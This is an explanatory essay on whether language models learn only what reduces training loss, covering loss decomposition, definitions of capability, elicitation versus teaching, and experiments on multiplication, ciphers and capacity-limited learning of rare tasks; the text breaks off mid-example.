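# Whether language models learn only what reduces training loss, and how to tell what a model cannot learn

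## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software around it picks one piece, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model to produce these probabilities rather than writing the rules themselves. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, to reduce one measured quantity, called the training loss.

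Many arguments about language models assume that a model learns whatever lowers the training loss and nothing else. Sceptics use this assumption to argue that a system built to predict text cannot have some further ability, while optimists use it to argue that any ability useful for predicting text will appear with enough training. To test this, we have to split both the assumption and the word "cannot" into specific claims that evidence could contradict.

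### How training works

A model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection. The layout of units and connections is the architecture. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, in which an "attention" mechanism lets the computation at each token draw on the most relevant earlier tokens.

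For text prediction, the training loss is the average surprise at each token that came next. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) treat this surprise as the length of the code needed to record the token using the model's predictions. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to record, and a token to which it gave one eighth takes three.

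The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent computes it on a batch of text, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many times. Because each step depends on the slope near the current weights, the procedure can stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the loss worse although much better weights exist elsewhere.

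Training runs in stages, and the loss can change from one stage to the next. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and method of every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes a convenient example:

- Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The Olmo models learned to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens for handling long documents. The result is the base model.
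- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to pairs of prompts and responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes of an earlier Olmo model.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and shifts the weights towards the chosen one.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from a fixed rule that checks the answer.

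Everything after pretraining is called post-training. For the larger Olmo model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the selective material, so a base model has already learned from more than ordinary web text. This matters when judging whether an ability existed before post-training.

A learner is an architecture together with a training procedure and its data, as distinct from any one trained model it produces.

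### "Only" and "all"

The assumption combines two claims. The "only" claim is that everything a model learns lowers the training loss. The "all" claim is that a model learns everything that would lower the loss. Either could be true without the other, because a model might learn everything useful along with many useless things, or learn only useful things but miss some.

"Only" comes in three strengths:

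- Strong: everything a model learns helps it to predict the very next token. Information inside the model that makes no difference to the next prediction would refute this.
- Moderate: everything a model learns lowers the loss somewhere in the training data, perhaps many tokens later. To refute this, researchers would need an ability, or a feature (a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks some property of the input), that never lowered the loss at any point in training. Deleting a feature from the finished model and seeing no rise in the loss is not quite enough, because the feature may have helped earlier or may have a duplicate.
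- Weak: the loss steers all learning, but a change to the weights that lowers the loss may bring by-products that do not. An ability that turned up in the same form whatever the loss, or before any training at all, would refute this.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) treats the strong version of the claim as a reasonable expectation and notes that it held on some synthetic tasks. It also points to a growing body of work in which transformers learn much more than they need to predict the next token.

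The weak version follows almost directly from how gradient descent works. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) adds a small experimental example. It compares tiny models with identical architectures, one trained to predict the next token and another to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and finds that the two objectives captured different information at different stages of training. But the weak version has few consequences, because it allows a model to gain abilities as by-products. Arguing that a model must lack an ability because it would not help predict text requires at least the moderate version.

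Any version of the claim must also specify which loss is meant. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started to refine it as one. Post-training similarly optimises a model for answering questions or pleasing users. They also argue that next-token prediction alone cannot explain why one model answers questions about baseball well and another gives good baking advice, since both predict tokens. This is a good argument against calling the models "just" next-token predictors, but it does not show that either model learned anything that failed to lower its loss.

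The "all" part of the claim has some mathematical support. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that approximately minimising the next-token loss yields a model whose text no tester of bounded size can distinguish from the training data. The tester is a small neural network that inspects a stretch of k tokens. A model that approximately minimised the loss would therefore need any ability whose absence such a tester could detect. The conclusion depends on the minimisation succeeding, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

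The loss is also an average, so it can improve while one skill gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows Pythia 160M, a small open model, on a task in which the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68, while accuracy on the names dropped below chance and then recovered. This temporary dip does not refute "all", which concerns where training ends up. To refute it, one would need to find an ability that would lower the loss but that training still fails to produce.

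### What counts as a capability

A model has a capability, on a natural definition, if it reliably gives right answers under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think most practitioners use something like this definition, but they object that a model can meet it without having the capability. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers. Their real example is BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts fail.

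Under their revised account, a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers) under which the model reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task. The output should change when the tester alters something relevant to the task, and it should stay the same when the tester alters something irrelevant. For multiplication, changing a digit in one of the numbers should change the answer, but replacing "what is" with "find the product of" should not. A model that passes this test but gets the answer wrong counts as trying and failing. "Trying" in this sense requires no intention or awareness.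 An evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest.

This separates two effects of post-training that raw scores combine. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly changes how often a model tries to do something, such as produce hate speech, and does not change how well it succeeds when it tries.

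The definition strains in several places:

- Suppose the suppression worked perfectly, so that no prompt at all could get the model to try. The conditional might still be true, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment: there must be some action practically available to the model, meaning one it has a fair probability of producing, by which it would do the task.
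- They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and treat prompts and other surrounding software as background conditions. A calculator could then count as a background condition, and a model that can call one would multiply any numbers whatever. They answer that sufficiently complex surroundings make a new model, and they admit that the boundary is largely a matter of convention.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights, so on this account it produces a different model. Success afterwards is only indirect evidence about the original. It counts for more when the fine-tuning took very little computing, but they set no threshold.
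- The definition asks for *some* set of conditions, so a denial has to cover every prompt anyone might write, which makes absence hard to show.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

"This model cannot multiply long numbers" can describe an architecture, a learner, one trained model, or only the behavior observed in that model.

An architecture cannot learn multiplication if no setting of its weights computes the product. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for transformers with a fixed number of layers whose internal numbers have only a small, fixed number of bits, as in the compressed formats that many developers use to run models. The width such a transformer needs grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits in the factors, because its units cannot hold the intermediate results.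 At standard precision, some setting of the weights multiplies correctly at a fixed depth, with a width that grows as the square of the number of digits. The low-precision result concerns ever longer numbers, so it does not rule out multiplication at four digits.

When the statement is about a learner, it means that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 examples of four-digit multiplication. It got about 1% of the products right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. The same two-layer architecture reached 100% when the examples at first included the written working and the researchers removed a little more of it at each pass. It reached 99% when they added a term to the loss for tracking the running sum, so the architecture was capable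 of the task. In the ordinary run, the model learned the outer digits of the product and then stalled on the middle four, at what the researchers take to be a local optimum.

Getting those digits right would have lowered the loss, so this is a counterexample to the claim that models learn "all" that lowers it, at least for small models. It is less clear how far this extends to larger ones. Bai and colleagues also cite a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95%.

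Saying that one trained model "cannot" do something means that it did not acquire the ability, regardless of what related models can do. Bai and colleagues looked for signs of this in their networks by training a probe, a simple predictor that tests whether a network's internal activations carry a given piece of information. The probe recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model than from the ordinary one. This is good evidence that the ordinary model lacks a quantity it needs, but it is not evidence against the architecture, since a network with the same layout multiplies perfectly.

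Finally, the model may have the ability and not show it. The successful model reads and writes numbers with the last digit first. If someone typed 1338 × 5105 in the usual order, the model would read it as 8331 × 5015 and should return 56997714, which is the correct product written backwards. Anyone unaware of the format would mark this wrong and conclude that the model cannot multiply.

The statements differ in strength. If no weights compute the product, no training run will find such weights and no finished model will have them. But a wrong answer does not show that a model lacks the ability, and a failed training run does not show that the architecture is incapable of it.

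Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects to calling multiplication hard for neural networks. He laid out two binary numbers as a grid and trained a network of 321 parameters to apply one local rule to it repeatedly. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned each step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it. The set-up helps the network considerably, because the grid already contains the products of the individual bits and the training supplied the right answer for every step. Still, Wei is right that a claim that a problem is hard should specify both the architecture and how the problem is written.

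### Elicitation and teaching

When a model starts to succeed at something it used to fail, the cause may be elicitation or teaching. Elicitation uses prompts, tools or light further training to bring out a capability the model already had. Teaching uses further training to give the model a capability it lacked. Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy can rise in both cases, and that before the training starts, a latent capability, one the model has but does not ordinarily show, can look exactly like an absent one. The difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with little data, whereas teaching a new one requires more.

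The name of the training method does not settle which of the two has happened, as Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue. Fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model can teach. Reinforcement learning can merely elicit, and often includes a penalty for moving far from the base model. In that case the ideal result of training is

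new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β),

where a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. Suppose a base model gives a certain wrong product a thousand times as often as the right one. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one and β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 22,000, and it becomes some 22 times as likely as the wrong one. The score would leap, although training had only reweighted answers that the base model could already give.

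An answer with a base probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but transformers give almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so zero can't be used to separate what a model can learn from what it can't. Li and Liu instead use what they call accessible support, the behaviours a model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. They concede there is no single way to measure it. For example, a correct product that appears once in a thousand samples is within reach if a tester draws ten thousand answers, but a tester who draws ten would probably miss it.

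## What the loss function implies about what a model learns

The loss for text prediction has a known minimum, so we can work out exactly what a perfect learner would produce. It is harder to say what this implies about a real model's abilities.

### The lowest possible loss

Take one context c, meaning the text so far. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected surprise in that context is

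L(q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. This quantity is the cross-entropy. Training lowers its average over all the contexts in the training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that average with one term for each length of context.

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits the loss into two parts:

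L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) and D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

H is the entropy of the next token. It depends only on the text, so no change to the model can reduce it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It can't be negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over the tokens that can occur gives

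Σ p(x) ln (q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is −D, apart from a constant factor. So D is at least zero, and it is zero only when q equals p. In any context that occurs, the true distribution therefore gives a lower loss than any other distribution.

Suppose that after "She ordered a cup of", the next word is "tea" half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time and "cocoa" a quarter of the time. The entropy is 1.5 bits. A model that gives these words probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½ respectively has a loss of 1.75 bits. Learning can remove the extra quarter of a bit, but the other 1.5 bits will remain in any model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about scale, that more parameters and more data reduce the loss above the entropy but do not change the entropy itself.

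*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides a model's loss above the minimum into error from too little data and error from too small a model. Gradient descent can add further error by stopping at a local optimum, as it did in the multiplication experiments.

In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, a token n places back helps with prediction only if the training text is long enough for its correlation with the next token to stand out from chance. The correlation weakens as n^(−β), while the sampling noise in a text of P tokens shrinks as 1/√P, so the distance over which a model can use the context grows as P^(1/(2β)). Using this growth rate and a measurement of how quickly entropy falls as the context gets longer, they correctly predicted how fast the loss fell with more data for small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The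 training text can therefore be too short to reveal a pattern that exists in the language and would lower the loss on new text.

The gap between current models' loss and the minimum possible loss on natural language is hard to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the losses of models of many sizes with a constant plus a term that shrinks as models grow, and took the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy. This worked for 8 × 8 pixel images, which billion-parameter models modeled almost perfectly. For language, even the largest models of the time gave no meaningful estimate.

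### The argument from the training objective

Some sceptics argue from the way a model was trained to what it is unable to do. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The model's only training was to predict text.
2. Training gives a model only what lowers its loss.
3. Predicting text rewards only certain abilities, such as command of grammar and common phrases.
4. The ability in question is not one of them.

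If all four are true, the model lacks the ability. But each needs its own support, and the loss formula provides very little.

The first premise is false of every widely used chatbot, because of post-training. Kelsey Piper illustrates this in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, and it continued the text with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. A model with instruction training answers the question, and does so in verse if asked. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour of chatbots comes from the later training. Her comparison doesn't establish this, because GPT-2 is also far smaller than the chatbots and, as she acknowledges, a weak text predictor. Still, an argument from the training objective has to include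 the objectives of post-training, which add to the rewarded abilities listed in the third premise.

The mathematics above does not support the second premise, the moderate "only" claim. The formula gives the best probabilities for the next token, but it does not specify the computation that produces them or what else that computation can do.

The third premise depends on what it takes to predict text well. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a transcript in which a physics student questions a professor, who thinks silently before answering. A model can predict part of the answer from grammar and familiar phrases, but knowing physics helps it predict the rest. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that a system can more easily predict what a fictional character will say next if it tracks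 the character's goals and which events the character knows about.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) offers a more careful version of the premise. It distinguishes formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language for purposes in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. The two can be separated in people, since some patients who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess and do arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues propose that next-word prediction lets a model master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence.

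The word "necessarily" matters because they accept that people express much of their reasoning and knowledge in language, so a model can learn it from language, and they leave the upper limit open. Their judgment that functional competence was patchy applies to models from 2024 and earlier. The patients show that a human brain keeps the two kinds of competence apart, but they don't show which kind lowers a model's loss, and on a physics transcript both would.

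Nolfi suggests a different limit, that models trained on human text will develop no abilities that humans lack, although they might perform familiar ones at a superhuman level. He reasons that human abilities shaped human language, so understanding it should require only abilities that humans have. This may be wrong, because text often records a result without the process that led to it. The professor's transcript leaves out the thinking, and a table of measurements leaves out the experiment. A system that could predict the measurements before reading them would have a lower loss, even though the scientist who wrote them down could not have predicted them. Nolfi thinks learning by trial and error has no such limit. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, so his limit would apply at most to what models learn in pretraining.

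People who use the argument often skip the last two premises and go straight from "it predicts tokens" to "it cannot reason". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings. Millière and Buckner accept such an argument only when it comes with evidence that a system of that kind can't do the thing in question.

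### Rare skills and the average loss

A calculation shows why we cannot support the fourth premise by saying that the ability would hardly affect the loss.

Imagine a skill that matters at one token in every million. Without it, the model's surprise at that token is 5 bits, meaning that it gives the right token a probability of 1 in 32. With the skill, the surprise is 1 bit, a probability of one half. The saving per token of text, on average, is

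(1/1,000,000) × (5 − 1) = 0.000004 bits.

No one would notice this on a graph of the loss. It would take 2,500 such skills to lower the average by a hundredth of a bit. But suppose that the model trains on 10 trillion tokens. The skill then comes up 10 million times, and over the whole run it saves

10,000,000 × 4 = 40 million bits,

or about five megabytes of code length.

The two figures describe the same reduction in loss, and the average is small only because it divides by all the tokens at which the skill makes no difference. A model can therefore keep acquiring abilities while its loss curve looks flat, and it may learn an ability that barely changes the average. The large total doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the skill, though, because the skill affects only about one token in a batch of a million, and that token's contribution to the gradient competes with those of all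 the others. Experiments are needed to find out which rare skills models learn in practice.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) shows that a smooth average loss curve can hide many sudden improvements that happen at different times. The researchers trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and tracked the loss on each example separately. Grouping examples whose losses fell at the same time revealed when the model learned each digit of the answer, but not when it learned to carry a 1 from one column to the next. To find that, they split each change in the loss into contributions from movement along particular directions in the space of weights, which showed that carrying was a skill with its own timing. They also found groups of examples that improved together in a model of English text.

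The last small reductions in loss can matter too. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to classify photographs. Larger models kept classifying better, at a steady rate, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had flattened out near its minimum. This evidence comes from images, but like the calculation, it suggests that a small part of the total loss may contain much of the information a later task needs.

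### Models with equal loss can behave differently

Small differences in loss can hide large differences in ability. Models with identical loss can also differ in ability, and *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes three such cases.

In one experiment on extrapolation, researchers trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules. The first is that the a's and b's are equal in number, and the second is that no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training data. The loss is an average over text that does occur, so it does not constrain how the model continues this prompt. A model could still follow the first rule by adding b's until the numbers match.

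The trained transformer did so in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs, up from zero before training. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one using examples chosen to encourage the rule and the other using examples chosen to undermine it. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but they varied widely in how well they extrapolated the rule.

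Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The result is mixed evidence for the claim that models learn only what reduces training loss. Matching the numbers of a's and b's lowers the loss on ordinary strings, so the rule was useful to learn. But applying it to malformed strings did not reduce the training loss, so that behaviour was a by-product.

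Their second case is a proof about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. They start with a distribution p that is known to have this ability and construct a second distribution q that is identical except on a few sequences that end in a long list of examples. On those sequences, they swap the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers, so q gives the wrong answer. Such prompts are extremely rare in the training distribution and become rarer as they get longer, so the divergence between p and q can be made arbitrarily small. This is the limiting case of the rare-skill calculation. The proof shows that a low loss does not guarantee in-context learning, but it does not show that gradient descent would ever arrive at anything like q, which has to be constructed deliberately.

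The third case concerns fine-tuning, which may change two networks differently if they compute the same function with different weights. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing what it computed. The resulting network had the same pretraining loss as one of the same size trained in the ordinary way, but their accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10%, which could not have been predicted from the loss alone.

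It is less clear how much freedom the loss leaves in practice. Real training text is so varied that few prompts are strictly impossible, so most of the freedom must be in how models respond to very rare ones. Models trained in the same way also tend to respond similarly where the loss doesn't determine the response. When Henighan and colleagues tested models of different sizes on mathematics problems harder than those in training, success depended mainly on how well a model did on the training problems, and size made no further difference. Loss predicted extrapolation well there, presumably because the models shared an architecture, a training method and therefore an inductive bias. Reizinger and colleagues had to add contrary examples to make models with equal loss diverge as far as they did.

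### Predicting strengths and weaknesses from the objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that even if the training objective doesn't determine what a model can do, it can be a good guide to which tasks will be hard for it. Autoregression means predicting each token from those before it. The researchers compare using the objective this way to explaining an animal's abilities by the problems its ancestors had to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds and finds them months later, and it has a better spatial memory than related birds that store less.

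"Embers of Autoregression" derives three predictions from the training objective. Models should do better on tasks that are common in internet text, on questions whose right answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser extent, on questions that are themselves likely text. These effects should appear even in tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as decoding a simple cipher.

"Embers of Autoregression" uses the shift cipher as its main example. This cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while other shifts are rare. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, correctly decoded the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" at a shift of 13. At a shift of 12, it turned the same message into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even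 at a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when the answer was a jumble of words.

The explanation uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a cipher, only one message could have produced the coded text. A model with perfect probabilities would give every other message a first factor of zero, so the second factor would not matter. A real model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several messages remain possible and it tends to choose the more ordinary one. The weakness therefore comes from the removable part of the loss. A model at the exact minimum would not have it, at least for the ciphers that occur in its training text.

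The prediction about common tasks is less distinctive, since neural networks usually do better with more practice, whatever their objective. The bias towards likely answers has more to do with learning to model text in particular.

McCoy and colleagues conclude only that some tasks are harder for these models, and explicitly do not say that the models are incapable of them. They used plain prompts for most of the tests, which is fair when comparing two conditions. Someone claiming that a model can't do a task at all would have to try the best prompts available.

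The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), supports this caution. The researchers ran some of the same tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. It did far better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters, although it used many more tokens of working to do so. When the researchers made alphabetical sorting harder by choosing words that all began with i, a gap between normal and reverse order reappeared.

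Other tests from that period fit this pattern. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models generally decoded familiar passages, such as Shakespeare quotations, better than text with less familiar wording. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and appears less often in training text than the ordinary shift cipher. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than the larger GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did better still. Reasoning training was therefore evidently only one of the ways to overcome the rarity of a task. These models are now old, so their scores don't show what current models can decode.

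McCoy and colleagues conclude that an account of a model's strengths and weaknesses should cover every kind of training it has had. This makes the approach more accurate but harder to apply, because developers rarely publish the details of post-training.

### What "just a next-token predictor" describes

The phrase "next-token predictor" can refer to how a model was trained or to how it produces its output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that critics often conflate the two. A chatbot still generates its answers one token at a time, even though text prediction was only part of its training. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as an opponent, is referring to how the model produces output when he writes that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He does not infer that the abilities are missing, and he adds that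 next-token prediction turned out to be enough for solving unfamiliar reasoning problems.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that reducing a model to token prediction stops at an arbitrary point, since one could equally say that it only multiplies numbers. If that description leaves out too much because developers adjusted the numbers to predict tokens, then "predicts tokens" also leaves out too much once developers have adjusted the model to answer questions. They think use alone does not change what a thing is for. They still call WD-40 just a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker designed it to displace water and does not appear to have changed it to lubricate better.

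WD-40 is, as they say, good at lubricating. Even if "just a water displacer" is the right account of its purpose, we can't work out from that everything the liquid can do. The same applies to a base model. It has been tuned only for prediction, so on this account it may well be just a next-token predictor, but it could still be able to solve physics problems.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander objects that the phrase "next-token predictor" confuses levels of explanation. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is thinking about numbers. He cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far along a curve in six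 dimensions, which it rotates to compare the count with the length of the line. The training objective explains why this mechanism exists, but finding out that the model counts characters requires looking inside it.

The analogy doesn't show that a model can learn any particular ability. Alexander grants that we can explain every human faculty through its effects on survival and reproduction, which is close to the "only" claim applied to evolution. A sceptic could accept everything he says about levels and still hold that a particular ability would never have helped to predict text. Nolfi's view gives the sceptic some support, because it holds that a model is less likely to acquire a skill the more indirectly that skill is connected to the task that training rewards. This is a reason to expect some abilities more than others, but Nolfi offers no way to measure how indirect a connection is,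 and he is himself surprised by how many distantly related skills the models acquired.

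## Useful skills that training fails to produce

The small transformers that stalled on four-digit multiplication are a counterexample to the claim that a model learns everything that would lower its loss. But it is hard to tell from one arithmetic task how common such failures are. Other researchers have tested the claim by training models on data designed so that particular skills would lower the loss. The models failed to learn some of these skills because more common ones used up the models' capacity. In a simple path-finding task, training failed to find the solution even though the model had plenty of capacity.

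### Why more data may not be enough

When a large model can do something that a smaller one can't, the smaller one may just need more training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that for some skills no amount of data would be enough. They start from the usual formula for how loss falls with scale:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (weights), D is the amount of training data, L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. With unlimited data, the last term (the data term) disappears, but the size term, A/N^α, stays. Huang and colleagues take α to be about 0.46, so a model with a tenth of the parameters has a size term 2.9 times as large. The larger model needs only a finite amount of data to reach a lower loss than the smaller model would with unlimited data. It does so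 once its data term is less than about 1.9 times its size term.

The formula summarises finite training runs and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, may not hold in the limit. It also gives only a total, so we can't tell from it whether a small model is slightly worse at everything or lacks whole skills.

### Which skills a small model keeps

Huang and colleagues built a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. The input is a list of random numbers, and each task is to compute certain weighted sums of its own part of the list. The model compresses the input into N numbers shared by all the tasks, and a separate read-out for each task computes the answer from them. In effect, the model can keep N features of the input. The models could learn each task on its own, so the architecture does not rule any of them out.

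Suppose that task k makes up a fraction π of the examples, and that its j-th feature has strength λ, meaning that leaving it out adds λ to the squared error on that task. Leaving the feature out then adds

utility = π × λ

to the average loss. The model with the lowest loss therefore keeps the N features with the highest utility. The theorem also covers models that blend several features in one slot. It adds up the tasks' feature matrices, weighted by frequency, and shows that the best N directions are the leading eigenvectors of the total. Because the tasks don't overlap, those eigenvectors are the individual features, ranked by utility.

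For example, take two tasks that make up 95% and 5% of the data, with feature strengths that fall as 1/j².

| Feature | Strength | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2nd | 0.25 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 3rd | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 4th | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 5th | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A model with four slots uses them all for the common task, because that task's fourth feature reduces the loss slightly more (0.059) than the rare task's first (0.050). If the series of features continues indefinitely, this model has removed 82% of the total loss and learned nothing about the rare task. A model with a fifth slot uses it for the rare task's first feature, which removes 61% of that task's loss. The model doesn't learn the rare task's second feature until it has ten slots.

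The cut-off depends on the data as well as the size of the model. If the rare task made up 6% of the examples, its first feature would have a utility of 0.060, slightly more than the common task's fourth feature, so the four-slot model would learn something about both tasks.

The rare feature would lower the loss if the model had a free slot. With only four slots, the model would have to give up a more valuable feature to make room, so the model that lacks the rare feature has the lowest loss possible at its size. A defender of the "all" claim could restate it to say that a model learns whichever set of skills lowers the loss most, given its capacity. The experiment is consistent with the restated claim, but that claim is much less useful. We can no longer use it to argue that a model must have a skill because the skill would help it predict text.

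The trained models closely followed the theorem. In the simplest version, where each task had a single feature, a model needed about k slots to learn the k-th most common task. Huang and colleagues ran some models for a million steps, ten times the normal length, and the loss on the missed tasks stayed close to the loss from always guessing the average. When the tasks differed in complexity, the models learned features in order of utility, not frequency alone, so a model could learn a feature of a rare task before it had finished learning a more common task.

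### Learning a rare task and then overwriting it

The theorem identifies the best final state, but a model is still trained on examples of the rare task, and each one changes its weights. Huang and colleagues worked out why these changes don't last in a small model.

Suppose all the slots hold common features, and the weakest of these has utility μ. Now tilt that slot by an angle θ towards a rare feature with utility u. The average loss changes by

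(μ − u) sin²θ.

With four slots in the example above, μ is 0.059 and u is 0.050, so any tilt raises the loss and later training reverses the tilt. With five slots, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.038, so a tilt lowers the loss and the rare feature replaces the common one in that slot.

A model with a single slot shows how quickly forgetting happens. If a rare example tilts the slot by a small angle, G training steps on the common task shrink the tilt to about e^(−2ηG) of its original size, where η is the step size. With η at 0.01 and 100 common steps between rare examples, about 14% of the tilt is left when the next rare example arrives, so the model has to start almost from scratch each time. Huang and colleagues call this an "update-and-forget loop".

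A larger model avoids this because, with enough slots, it captures nearly all of the common tasks' signal, and those tasks then barely change the rest of the model. The gradient from the common tasks is at most 2√(λδ), where λ is the utility of the strongest common feature and δ is the part of the common tasks' signal that the model has not yet captured.

The researchers tested this explanation by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplying many examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide models retained most of what they had learned and added to it. Models of every width saw the same number of examples, so a shortage of examples can't explain the difference.

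### The same pattern in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained ordinary language models of the OLMo family, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text. Into this text they inserted tasks that the models would not otherwise have met. They picked 100 random words and secretly assigned each a value from 0 to 99. Every example had three words:

- In the comparison task, the third word showed whether the first had a lower value than the second. In "address analyze pony", for instance, "pony" stands for "true".
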